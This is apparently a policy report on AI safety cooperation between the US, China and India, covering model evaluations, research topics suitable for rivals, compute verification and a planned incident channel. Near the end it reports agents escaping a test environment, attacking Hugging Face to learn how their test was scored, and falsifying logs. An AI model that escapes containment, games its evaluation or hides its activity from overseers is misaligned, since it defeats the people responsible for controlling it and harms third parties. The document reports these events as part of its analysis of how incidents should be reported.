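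But CAISI has published results that an advocate for American companies would have left out. V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly available attack designed to hijack an agent, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Without it, the scores would have been 5 to 10 per cent lower. CAISI also chose the benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. Britain's participation in the Kimi K3 test adds credibility, though Beijing may not regard a close American ally as neutral.

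A better reply is that anyone can download the models and repeat the public tests. A laboratory in Shanghai or Chennai could run ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's exploit-building test, on GLM-5.2 and publish any results that differ. Until one publishes such results, the objection is a good reason to ignore Lutnick's adjectives but a weak reason to reject the numbers.

The safeguard comparisons tested the models under different conditions. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its online service, while the American models had their companies' filters switched on. This is a fair test of what a criminal could download, but it may be unfair to Z.ai's paid service. Critics of Chinese companies should say whether they mean the downloadable model or the paid service.

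Rankings also need a date, because they can change within months. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. In the same article, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap between US and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". CAISI's eight-month figure gives a different impression.

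### Ratings of company practice

Model tests show little about how a company makes decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge this for nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave the evidence to seven outside experts, including Zeng Yi. They graded each company in six areas, and the company's overall score is the average of those grades, with an A worth 4.

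Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, both a D-minus, while DeepSeek failed with 0.47. Anthropic came first with 2.66, only a C-plus. All three Chinese companies received an F for both risk assessment and existential safety. But the results don't divide neatly by country. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed overall, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta on current harms.

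The index partly measures openness to foreigners. One indicator is whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, which Z.ai did and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Others cover reporting to the G7, which China doesn't belong to, and signing a European code of practice. The institute briefed the experts on Chinese regulation to reduce such bias, but it admits it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A funder who sees an F for risk assessment should therefore ask the company for its unpublished tests. If the company refuses to show them even in confidence, the grade is probably fair.

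### How to check a claim

A claim about either country can usually be checked in five steps. For example, a foreign official might hear at a conference that "China requires frontier models to be tested for loss of control".

1. Find the original text. The claim probably goes back to TC260's Framework 2.0 of September 2025, and Geopolitechs published a version in both languages. The checker should search the Chinese for *shikong* (失控, "out of control"), read the whole passage, and then do the same with version 3.0.
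2. Establish its legal force. Both frameworks are voluntary. The CAC's compulsory assessment of public chatbots puts political content first, and the first national standards concentrate on current harms, as Concordia AI found.
3. Look for the budget and staff. CAICT's benchmark covers loss of control, so China can run such tests, but companies choose whether to take them.
4. Look for enforcement or published tests. There seems to be no public case of the CAC blocking a model because it failed a test for loss of control. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights by its own decision, and because of hacking.
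5. Ask two specialists who disagree. Alex Colville of China Media Project has criticised Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment by name for seeing too much agreement between Chinese and Western ideas of safety. Asked whether China is serious, they would probably give different answers. It is more useful to ask each of them which provision a company would break by releasing a model without the test.

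The claim is false. It would be accurate to say that China requires public chatbots to pass an assessment focused mainly on content, and that official but voluntary texts recommend precautions against loss of control. This could change quickly. In a July 2026 speech that MIRI quotes, Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring and early-warning systems, and for measures to "forestall loss of control". The checker should repeat the second step whenever TC260 or the CAC publishes a new rule on agents.

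Starting with the third step saves time when checking an Indian claim. The text is easy to find, and the lack of a director or a budget line is often enough to judge the claim.

### How Chinese and Indian readers misjudge American policy

Foreign readers can just as easily mistake an American proposal for a rule. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House of Representatives committees called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Their report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), makes 12 recommendations, none of which is law. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the main restriction already in force was a narrower order that keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian agencies. The report also has a classified annex, so foreigners can't see all the American evidence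 either.

Three months earlier the White House had told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not go through its new voluntary safety tests, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Other officials were considering restrictions at the time. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, found that most officials saw these models as a threat but disagreed about what to do. An analyst in Beijing would expect a ban after reading only the committee's report, or indifference after reading only about the White House meeting.

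Chinese ministries tend to see separate US actions as one coordinated plan. In September 2026 the FBI and two other agencies issued a security advisory accusing four Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. The advisory imposed no penalty, but the Commerce Ministry replied that Washington wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry had some grounds for suspicion, because the US treasury secretary had already threatened sanctions over distillation.

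Indian readers don't need a translation, but they can still misjudge a document's authority. A company like Sarvam, which offers customers Chinese models, might take the headlines about a ban to mean it will lose its American clients. Even if Congress adopted the recommendations, they would mainly affect companies that work for the federal government or run critical infrastructure.

Translation projects mostly help English speakers to understand China. CSET accepts requests to translate particular documents, and DigiChina links to the full Chinese original so that readers can check its wording. CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, has defined AI and weapons terms from Chinese sources. Such definitions can stop negotiators from agreeing on a word that each understands differently.

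Western news about AI already reaches Chinese readers quickly, so more translation into Chinese would add little. Readers in both countries would gain more from a one-page note on each major American document, in Chinese and English. The note would explain who wrote the document, whether it binds anyone, who could enforce it and what would have to happen before it became law. A funder could pay an American lawyer and a Chinese editor to write these notes within a week of each document's publication, before misreadings become widely accepted.

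## Choosing AI safety subjects on which rivals can work together

A funder with a reliable partner in Beijing still has to agree with that partner on a research subject. A poor choice can do harm even if everyone is honest, because some safety research also makes models more capable or reveals secrets.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to tell safer subjects from riskier ones. It distinguishes coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Ministers coordinated when they signed the 2024 Seoul statement on AI, while the British and American institutes collaborated when they tested a model jointly. Coordination usually reveals less, so rivals can often start with it.

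### How cooperation can harm a participant

Bucknall and colleagues consider four kinds of harm:

- Joint work can advance AI everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made chatbots better behaved but also more useful.
- It can help a rival catch up. Testers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and a partner who learns such a trick during a safety test can use it for anything.
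- It can expose secrets that have little to do with AI. A team that estimates how much damage an AI system could do to a country's power grid has to know where the grid is weak.
- It can give a dishonest partner an opening to hide a flaw in shared software, for example, or to misuse shared computers.

Universities already check a foreign colleague's identity, military links and presence on sanctions lists. These checks seldom cover the technical content of a project, so an honest professor with no military links could pass all of them and still take home a technique that speeds up a rival's models.

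### Which research areas come out best

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of research against each harm.

| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
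| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident or a threshold at which a developer should stop. They score best because the two sides only have to write down what they both already know, and nobody needs access to a model. Two countries could even agree on how to protect model weights from theft without describing any company's actual defences. The main danger is political. Governments and companies have long used standards bodies to favour their own industries, and they could turn a protocol that began as good science against foreign competitors.

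Verification is a good subject for rivals to work on together because it checks a claim that someone has already made. If a developer declares how much computing it used to train a model, an inspector can check the figure without learning how the model works. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. But inspectors in a data centre might notice what hardware and security systems it has. A partner could also build a hidden flaw into the verification method and use it later to fake compliance. Developing the method in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make that harder.

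Evaluations are riskier because testing for dangerous capabilities requires getting the best performance out of a model. In cyber and biological tests, the questions may also contain expert knowledge. Some work on testing avoids both problems, such as checking whether a model scored well only because it had seen the answers in training. The risk of sharing infrastructure varies just as much. A shared computing cluster for safety research could be used to train a weapon system, whereas sharing Inspect, the British institute's testing software, gives away very little.

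Research on how models work internally isn't in the table, but the same reasoning counts against cooperating on it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that discoveries from this research have sometimes inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would especially help Chinese companies that are short of chips.

Bucknall and colleagues based the ratings on judgement rather than measurement, and deliberately left out the benefits of working on each subject. A protocol can score "minimal" on every harm because it is too vague to matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists verification, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas of mutual interest, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for this, so it endorses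 their view but is not a separate finding.

### What scientists already do together

American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in about a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner and was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Chinese authors are also less prominent in safety than in AI research generally, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*.

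These figures show that academics can work together without waiting for their governments, subject to export law, but not that the work was harmless. In 2015, for example, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China published deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. The figures are also weak evidence about companies, which do most frontier research and have more to lose by sharing it.

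### Where official and company documents agree

A subject is easier to propose if both countries already worry about it at home. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for such subjects in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. The documents include laws, standards, company white papers and papers announcing new models. The paper leaves out international declarations to focus on what each country's leaders and companies tell people at home.

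Researchers who could read both languages read the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each one discussed. Two of them separately rated how far the countries agreed on each subject, then settled any differences in their ratings by discussion. They called an overlap strong if nearly all the passages agreed, moderate if there was agreement but also clear differences, and weak if the differences outweighed the agreement.

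| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; lack of robustness; bias; systems that nobody can explain | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
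| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; controls on inputs; pilot schemes |

The United States and China agree most on ordinary product quality, which has the least to do with catastrophe. On dangerous capabilities, they used similar words for different things. American officials wanted to know whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon more than the internet already does. China's CAICT put hazardous chemicals in the same category of forbidden content as gambling and pornography. An American laboratory might therefore compare how far people get with and without the model, while a Chinese one might check whether the answer contains a banned recipe. The laboratories should compare a few sample questions before they announce a joint project on "chemical safety".

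The comparison is also dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden executive order that the Trump administration has since rescinded. In China, meanwhile, CAICT's newer benchmark and TC260's frameworks cover loss of control. Chinese coverage of dangerous capabilities may therefore have grown just as the American side lost its main document.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. This conflicts less than it seems to with the higher risk that Bucknall and colleagues see in evaluations, because two governments can agree on a testing protocol without showing each other the test questions. The protocol could require a test of whether each frontier model can help users with pathogens, and specify what result should stop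 a release. Siddiqui and colleagues prefer that technical standards bodies handle reliability and robustness, which these bodies can treat as matters of commercial product safety.

### What negotiators think is possible

Talks can make no progress even when both sides share a concern. Before the September 2026 summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, polled 13 experts for ChinaTalk. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial dialogues. Each expert rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that government talks would make real progress) and on value in reducing serious risks.

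Only two topics passed 50 per cent for feasibility among the former officials: nuclear risk, on which the two countries had reached an understanding under Biden, and using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The AI safety group was more optimistic about almost every topic and thought the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value across the panel, the leading topics were AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

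In a group of seven, one person changing a rating by two points moves the average by almost 0.3. Kimmel found the officials among his own contacts and took some of the topics from Siddiqui and colleagues, so his poll isn't an independent check on their list. All seven former officials were American, so their answers show what American negotiators expect Beijing to accept. Nobody seems to have asked retired Chinese diplomats to rate the same twelve topics, which would be cheap and useful.

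The former officials are probably better judges of government talks than the safety specialists, because they have watched such talks fail. But a foundation mostly pays for work between institutions, which the officials were not rating. Two universities could compare methods for securing open-source software next month if their lawyers approved. A subject's low score in the poll is therefore a good reason not to make a project depend on a summit, but a weaker reason to drop the subject.

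### Whether to help a rival make safer models

RAND advises Americans to talk with China about risk-management procedures, incident reporting or how to run a safety institute, rather than technical matters. A technical test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could also be used to train a model to carry them out. Even a pure safety improvement could backfire, because an army may put an AI system in charge of something important once it seems reliable enough, much as people drive faster with seatbelts and good brakes.

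Chinese researchers are likely to discover most of the same techniques themselves. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if progress speeds up. If the United States shares a technique that a Chinese laboratory would have found within six months, it gives up a lead of up to six months in that technique.

The best reply to RAND is that an unsafe Chinese model endangers Americans and Indians as well as Chinese people, especially when anyone can download it. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and concluded that American laboratories must keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But keeping that lead would not stop criminals from using the weights they already have, and better safeguards might make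 the next Chinese model harder to misuse.

The best precedent for sharing comes from RAND. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. American officials later refused to share the technology with Pakistan, partly because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

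A funder can ask whether the Americans can explain a safety technique without giving away anything more valuable, and whether it would tempt the recipient to take greater risks. A better way to make open-weight models refuse requests about pathogens does fairly well on both counts. A general method for making AI agents more reliable does badly on the second, because armies also want reliable agents.

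The US government looks unlikely to help with such techniques for now. President Trump said in September that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Researchers can still publish their safety work openly, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even research by one country could make practices safer everywhere.

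Non-technical exchange is also worth having in itself. RAND noted in 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, so Americans who want such a system could learn from Chinese mistakes. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai in March 2026 to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI. Such a meeting reveals almost nothing that either side would want to hide. It also helps people get to know each other, which RAND thinks made later nuclear cooperation with Moscow possible.

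### How countries could verify an agreement

Rivals can promise more if they can check each other's promises. In 2015 China and the United States agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their companies. Kimmel calls the agreement unenforceable, because neither government trusted the other to judge intent. Trump and Xi's November 2026 understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI has a similar weakness. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

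A limit on training is easier to check because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. If two governments agreed to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations, verification could work in three steps.

1. Count the chips. Under the scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), important companies in the chip supply chain would register their factories with a central verifier. The verifier could then compare the number of chips made with the number in declared data centres.
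2. Inspect the data centres. Inspectors could install their own cameras, aimed at the chips, to see whether anyone adds, removes or rewires them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban large training runs, also provides for inspectors on site. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which increasingly supplements inspections with round-the-clock surveillance.
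3. Find out what the chips are doing. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, while chips that answer users' questions can work in much smaller groups. The draft treaty would limit the speed of the connections between chips, so that a data centre could serve users but not train a large model. Under an agreement that allowed training, the developer would instead have to prove how much computing each run had used.

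A rough calculation shows how accurate the count must be. Assume that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a round figure for a modern AI chip. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 30,000 chips would then take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 30,000) ≈ 8.3 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 96 days.

With 1,000 hidden chips, the same run would take nearly eight years, so the inspectors could miss a few hundred without much risk. But 1,000 hidden chips could do the estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations used to train Kimi K2.5 in less than six months. A lower threshold would cover more of the models that matter, but it would require a much more accurate count of chips.

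| Part of the system | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | American export licences; a new American rule on identifying the users of some foreign data centres | A register that includes China's own chips |
| Inspection | Cameras that data-centre owners run for their own security | A right of entry for foreign inspectors |
| Checks on training | Early research on tamper-resistant chips and cryptographic proofs | A method that both governments trust |

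The new rule took effect on 16 November. It applies to data centres outside the United States that serve companies in China and several other countries, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Proposals for the Commerce Department to track individual chips are still bills in the Senate. American authorities already struggle to keep count of US exports, and suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The rule is also meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, so Beijing is unlikely to accept it as the basis for a shared register.

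A private funder can't obtain a right of entry, but it can pay for work on verification methods. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together to try out ways of verifying limits on nuclear tests, which helped later arms-control agreements. A university in Beijing and one in Britain could do something similar for AI on a small scale. Each would train a harmless model on ordinary chips and try to deceive the other about how much computing it had used, and both would publish the tricks that worked.

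### A worked comparison: incident reports or joint cyber tests

A foundation might consider projects to create a common format for reporting serious AI incidents and to jointly test how well models carry out cyberattacks.

The format could fit on one page. It would record when someone noticed the problem, whether the system was still running, what it did, whether its operators could stop it, who else might be at risk, and whom to call. It would leave out model weights and working attack code. In the joint tests, each side would bring its strongest model to a shared simulated network, and both teams would watch how far the models got.

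*The scores below are illustrative judgements, and the chances of completion are guesses. For harm, 1 is minimal, 2 minimal to moderate, 3 moderate and 4 severe.*

| | Incident-report format | Joint cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Advances AI everywhere | 1 | 2 |
| Helps a rival catch up | 1 | 3 |
| Exposes other secrets | 2 | 4 |
| Gives an opening for harm | 2 | 3 |
| Benefit if completed (0 to 10) | 5 | 8 |
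| Chance of completion | 50% | 10% |
| Expected benefit | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The format gets a 2 for secrets because a completed report could reveal an unfixed weakness. It gets another 2 because a government could file a false report to shift blame. The joint tests score worse because each team would see the other's attack methods and its techniques for getting the most out of a model, and could use both afterwards. But the tests would bring more benefit if they happened, since each side would have direct evidence of what the other's models can do.

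The format does less harm on every line and has a higher expected benefit, so the foundation doesn't have to weigh harm against benefit. The ranking would also hold even if the guesses were fairly far off. The joint tests would match the format's expected benefit only if their chance of completion were 31 per cent or the format's fell to 16 per cent.

The format is also timely because the American and Chinese governments have agreed on an incident channel, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that when the governments announced the channel, they had not made clear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Two research groups could test a draft format by separately filling it in for a public case, such as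 the July attack on Hugging Face. If only one group classed the attack as serious, they would have found a problem that is better discovered before an emergency.

A foundation that still wants to work on cyber risk has safer options. Two laboratories could separately run a public test on the same open-weight model, which would keep most of the harms minimal because both already have the model and the questions. They could also repair open-source software, as the former officials proposed, provided that each team reports the vulnerabilities it finds to the software's maintainers before telling the other team.

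Bessent said in November that he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing such practices is much closer to sharing a protocol than to testing models jointly, so researchers who want to contribute should offer procedures rather than attack tools.

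### What changes when the partner is India

India isn't competing to build the most advanced AI, so an American or British laboratory has less reason to fear that a shared technique will help a rival catch up. Cooperation is also politically easier. In November 2026, India joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which commits them to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, according to VOA.

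Joint cyber testing therefore becomes more realistic. If its chance of completion rose from 10 to 40 per cent, its expected benefit in the table would rise from 0.8 to 3.2, higher than that of the incident format. The partners would still have to keep attack code secret, because a leak from Delhi would do as much damage as one from Beijing. A good first model to test would be an open-weight one that an Indian company such as Sarvam plans to offer its customers, since the result could change what the company does.

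Some subjects are also more valuable in India. Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation is especially useful for testing models in many languages, because no single country has all the linguistic and cultural knowledge needed. Ready-made testing software also matters more, because India's safety institute has few staff of its own. The main risk with an Indian partner is usually that nobody will have time to use the results.

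India could be a good place to try out inspection methods for verification, in a data centre with no frontier secrets to protect. India has trained no model with anywhere near 10²⁶ operations. The IndiaAI Mission's 45,000 processors could in theory reach that figure in a little over two months if they all matched the assumed speed and worked as one system, but in practice many users share them.

A shared format for reporting AI incidents should include India from the start, because an agent that escapes in California or Hangzhou may do damage in Mumbai. The format should standardise the questions but not the reporting deadlines, because India and China have different deadlines and neither is likely to change its rules for a research project. India and China are also rivals, and an Indian power company won't want the Chinese government to read about its weak points, so a project with the US,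 China and India should begin with incidents that are already public.

China's foreign ministry objected to the November declaration, criticising closed and exclusive groupings. Researchers who develop tests with an Indian partner should publish their methods where they safely can, so that a laboratory in Shanghai can use them without joining a grouping.

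## Official talks between the United States and China

Scientists can help prepare for an incident channel or a limit on training, but governments have to agree to it. American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI on and off since 2023. By early December 2026 they had agreed on a statement about nuclear weapons, a series of talks, and an incident channel, and had reached an understanding about military decisions. The channel doesn't seem to have opened yet, and neither side has published the text of the understanding.

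### From Woodside to Washington

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 for the two countries' first high-level talks on AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up a hotline for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times, and they approved further talks between officials.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the meeting went badly. The Americans had sent a large delegation to discuss runaway AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed the danger as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap".

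Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima in November 2024, shortly after Donald Trump won the presidential election. They agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The newspaper describes this more broadly as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the agreement would still allow software that sorts radar signals for a general. Neither government gave up anything it was known to want. Sullivan valued the agreement mainly as proof that the two countries could cooperate on AI.

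He urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks. The new administration preferred to leave AI companies alone and showed little interest, so the talks lapsed in 2025.

The United States and China revived official talks on AI in the spring of 2026 because both were alarmed by how well Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, could break into computer systems. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly discussed an emergency channel, though a senior American official said its form was undecided. A few days after the visit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

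The American government presumably worried about what would happen once others could build such a model, and the Chinese government about what Americans could already do to Chinese networks. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said in May that almost no American policymakers favoured formal discussions with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a race that one country would win outright.

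The two governments held the first session of the new dialogue in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) announced it on 21 September. The session was part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and China's Commerce Ministry, not its Foreign Ministry, reported on the results. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating the incident channel.

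Trade negotiators from the two countries meet often, so AI now has a regular place in official talks, which it lacked after the Geneva meeting. But these negotiators know more about tariffs than about AI agents, and either side could offer concessions on safety in return for something else. The AI talks may also suffer if the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, collapses.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

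After Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit on 25 September, each government published its own account of the results. The American account is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the American account's main provisions on AI, and *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) also covers them. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese government's list of eight results.

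| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | By November | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" | Doesn't mention any such agreement |

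The substance is almost the same. Neither government promised to slow down, test or withhold anything, and neither defined an incident.

The disagreement over the name is mostly about Trump's preferences. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", but did not adopt the term. But the name could cause trouble in an emergency. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could claim that the model involved wasn't superintelligent. The channel's rules should define an incident by what happened, whatever either government calls the technology.

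According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An AI agent that broke into a military network might fall under both arrangements, so someone has to decide in advance which line to use.

### Shenzhen and the plan to meet in Miami

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. Nine days later, Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also mentions a planned action plan for the whole relationship and more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s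 best option to contain chip row*.

Bessent is the only source for the best-known result. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. These promises differ, because a ship's defence system that automatically fires at an incoming missile would break the first but probably not the second. Xi's reported remark about human control was about AI in general, so it doesn't settle which one he accepted.

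Trump announced on the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

There is little sign of progress on the incident channel. The two governments agreed in September to establish it, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times describes an agreement in principle to explore a way of notifying each other. It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue held its promised November session or the leaders' meeting replaced it.

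The next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News in early December that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December, Sputnik Türkiye's *Trump* (2026) quoted him as saying only that China would be represented. Beijing said in September Xi intended to go, but it doesn't seem to have confirmed the visit. Tariff cuts and the expiring truce will probably take up most of any meeting, so a working channel would be welcome but is unlikely.

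Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University sensibly suggests judging all these summits by whether they create working arrangements that leave the presidents with fewer disputes to settle themselves. By that test, naming a contact office and giving its telephone number would be more useful than issuing another statement about human control.

### How an incident channel would work

Bessent wants each side to promptly warn the other about serious incidents with its own models. A channel for these warnings can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack and help the victim limit the damage. The governments have not announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

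The July attack on Hugging Face illustrates the difficulties. During a test of their cyber skills, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to contain them. METR, a research group that investigated the case, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. VOA reported that the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

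The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. A government that relied on OpenAI to notice the problem would have had nothing to report during that week.

Now suppose that a similar swarm from an American laboratory gets into a hospital in Chengdu and its patient records and scanners stop working. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, because Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. *The hospital case is invented, and so are the probabilities in it.*

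1. **Reporting at home.** Chinese rules give the hospital at most four hours to report the attack. The American laboratory may not yet know that its agents are involved. Beijing would therefore probably have to start the conversation, so the channel has to carry questions as well as warnings. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents. *Undecided: which companies must report, and how quickly.*

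2. **The threshold.** Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Under that rule, Washington should warn Beijing as soon as it learns of the break-in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutting down. That would produce fewer false alarms, but the warning might come after the scanners had failed. A sensible compromise would be to require a message for any break-in at a hospital, power company or similar body, and for other break-ins only if the agents are still running. *Undecided: the threshold.*

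3. **The responsible office.** Someone with technical knowledge has to answer at any hour, since the middle of the afternoon in Washington is the middle of the night in Beijing. CAISI and China's computer emergency response centre would be reasonable candidates. CnAISDA would be a poor one, because its relationship to the government is unclear. The office also needs permission to answer during a political quarrel. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. *Undecided: the office on either side, and its authority.*

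4. **The message.** The American office would report when the agents entered the network, which internet addresses they used, whether the laboratory had stopped them, and whom the hospital's engineers should call. It should also list what it doesn't know. If the agents falsified their logs, an early claim that they had touched only one hospital could be wrong, and a correction the next day would look like a lie. *Undecided: the format, the language and the deadline for updates.*

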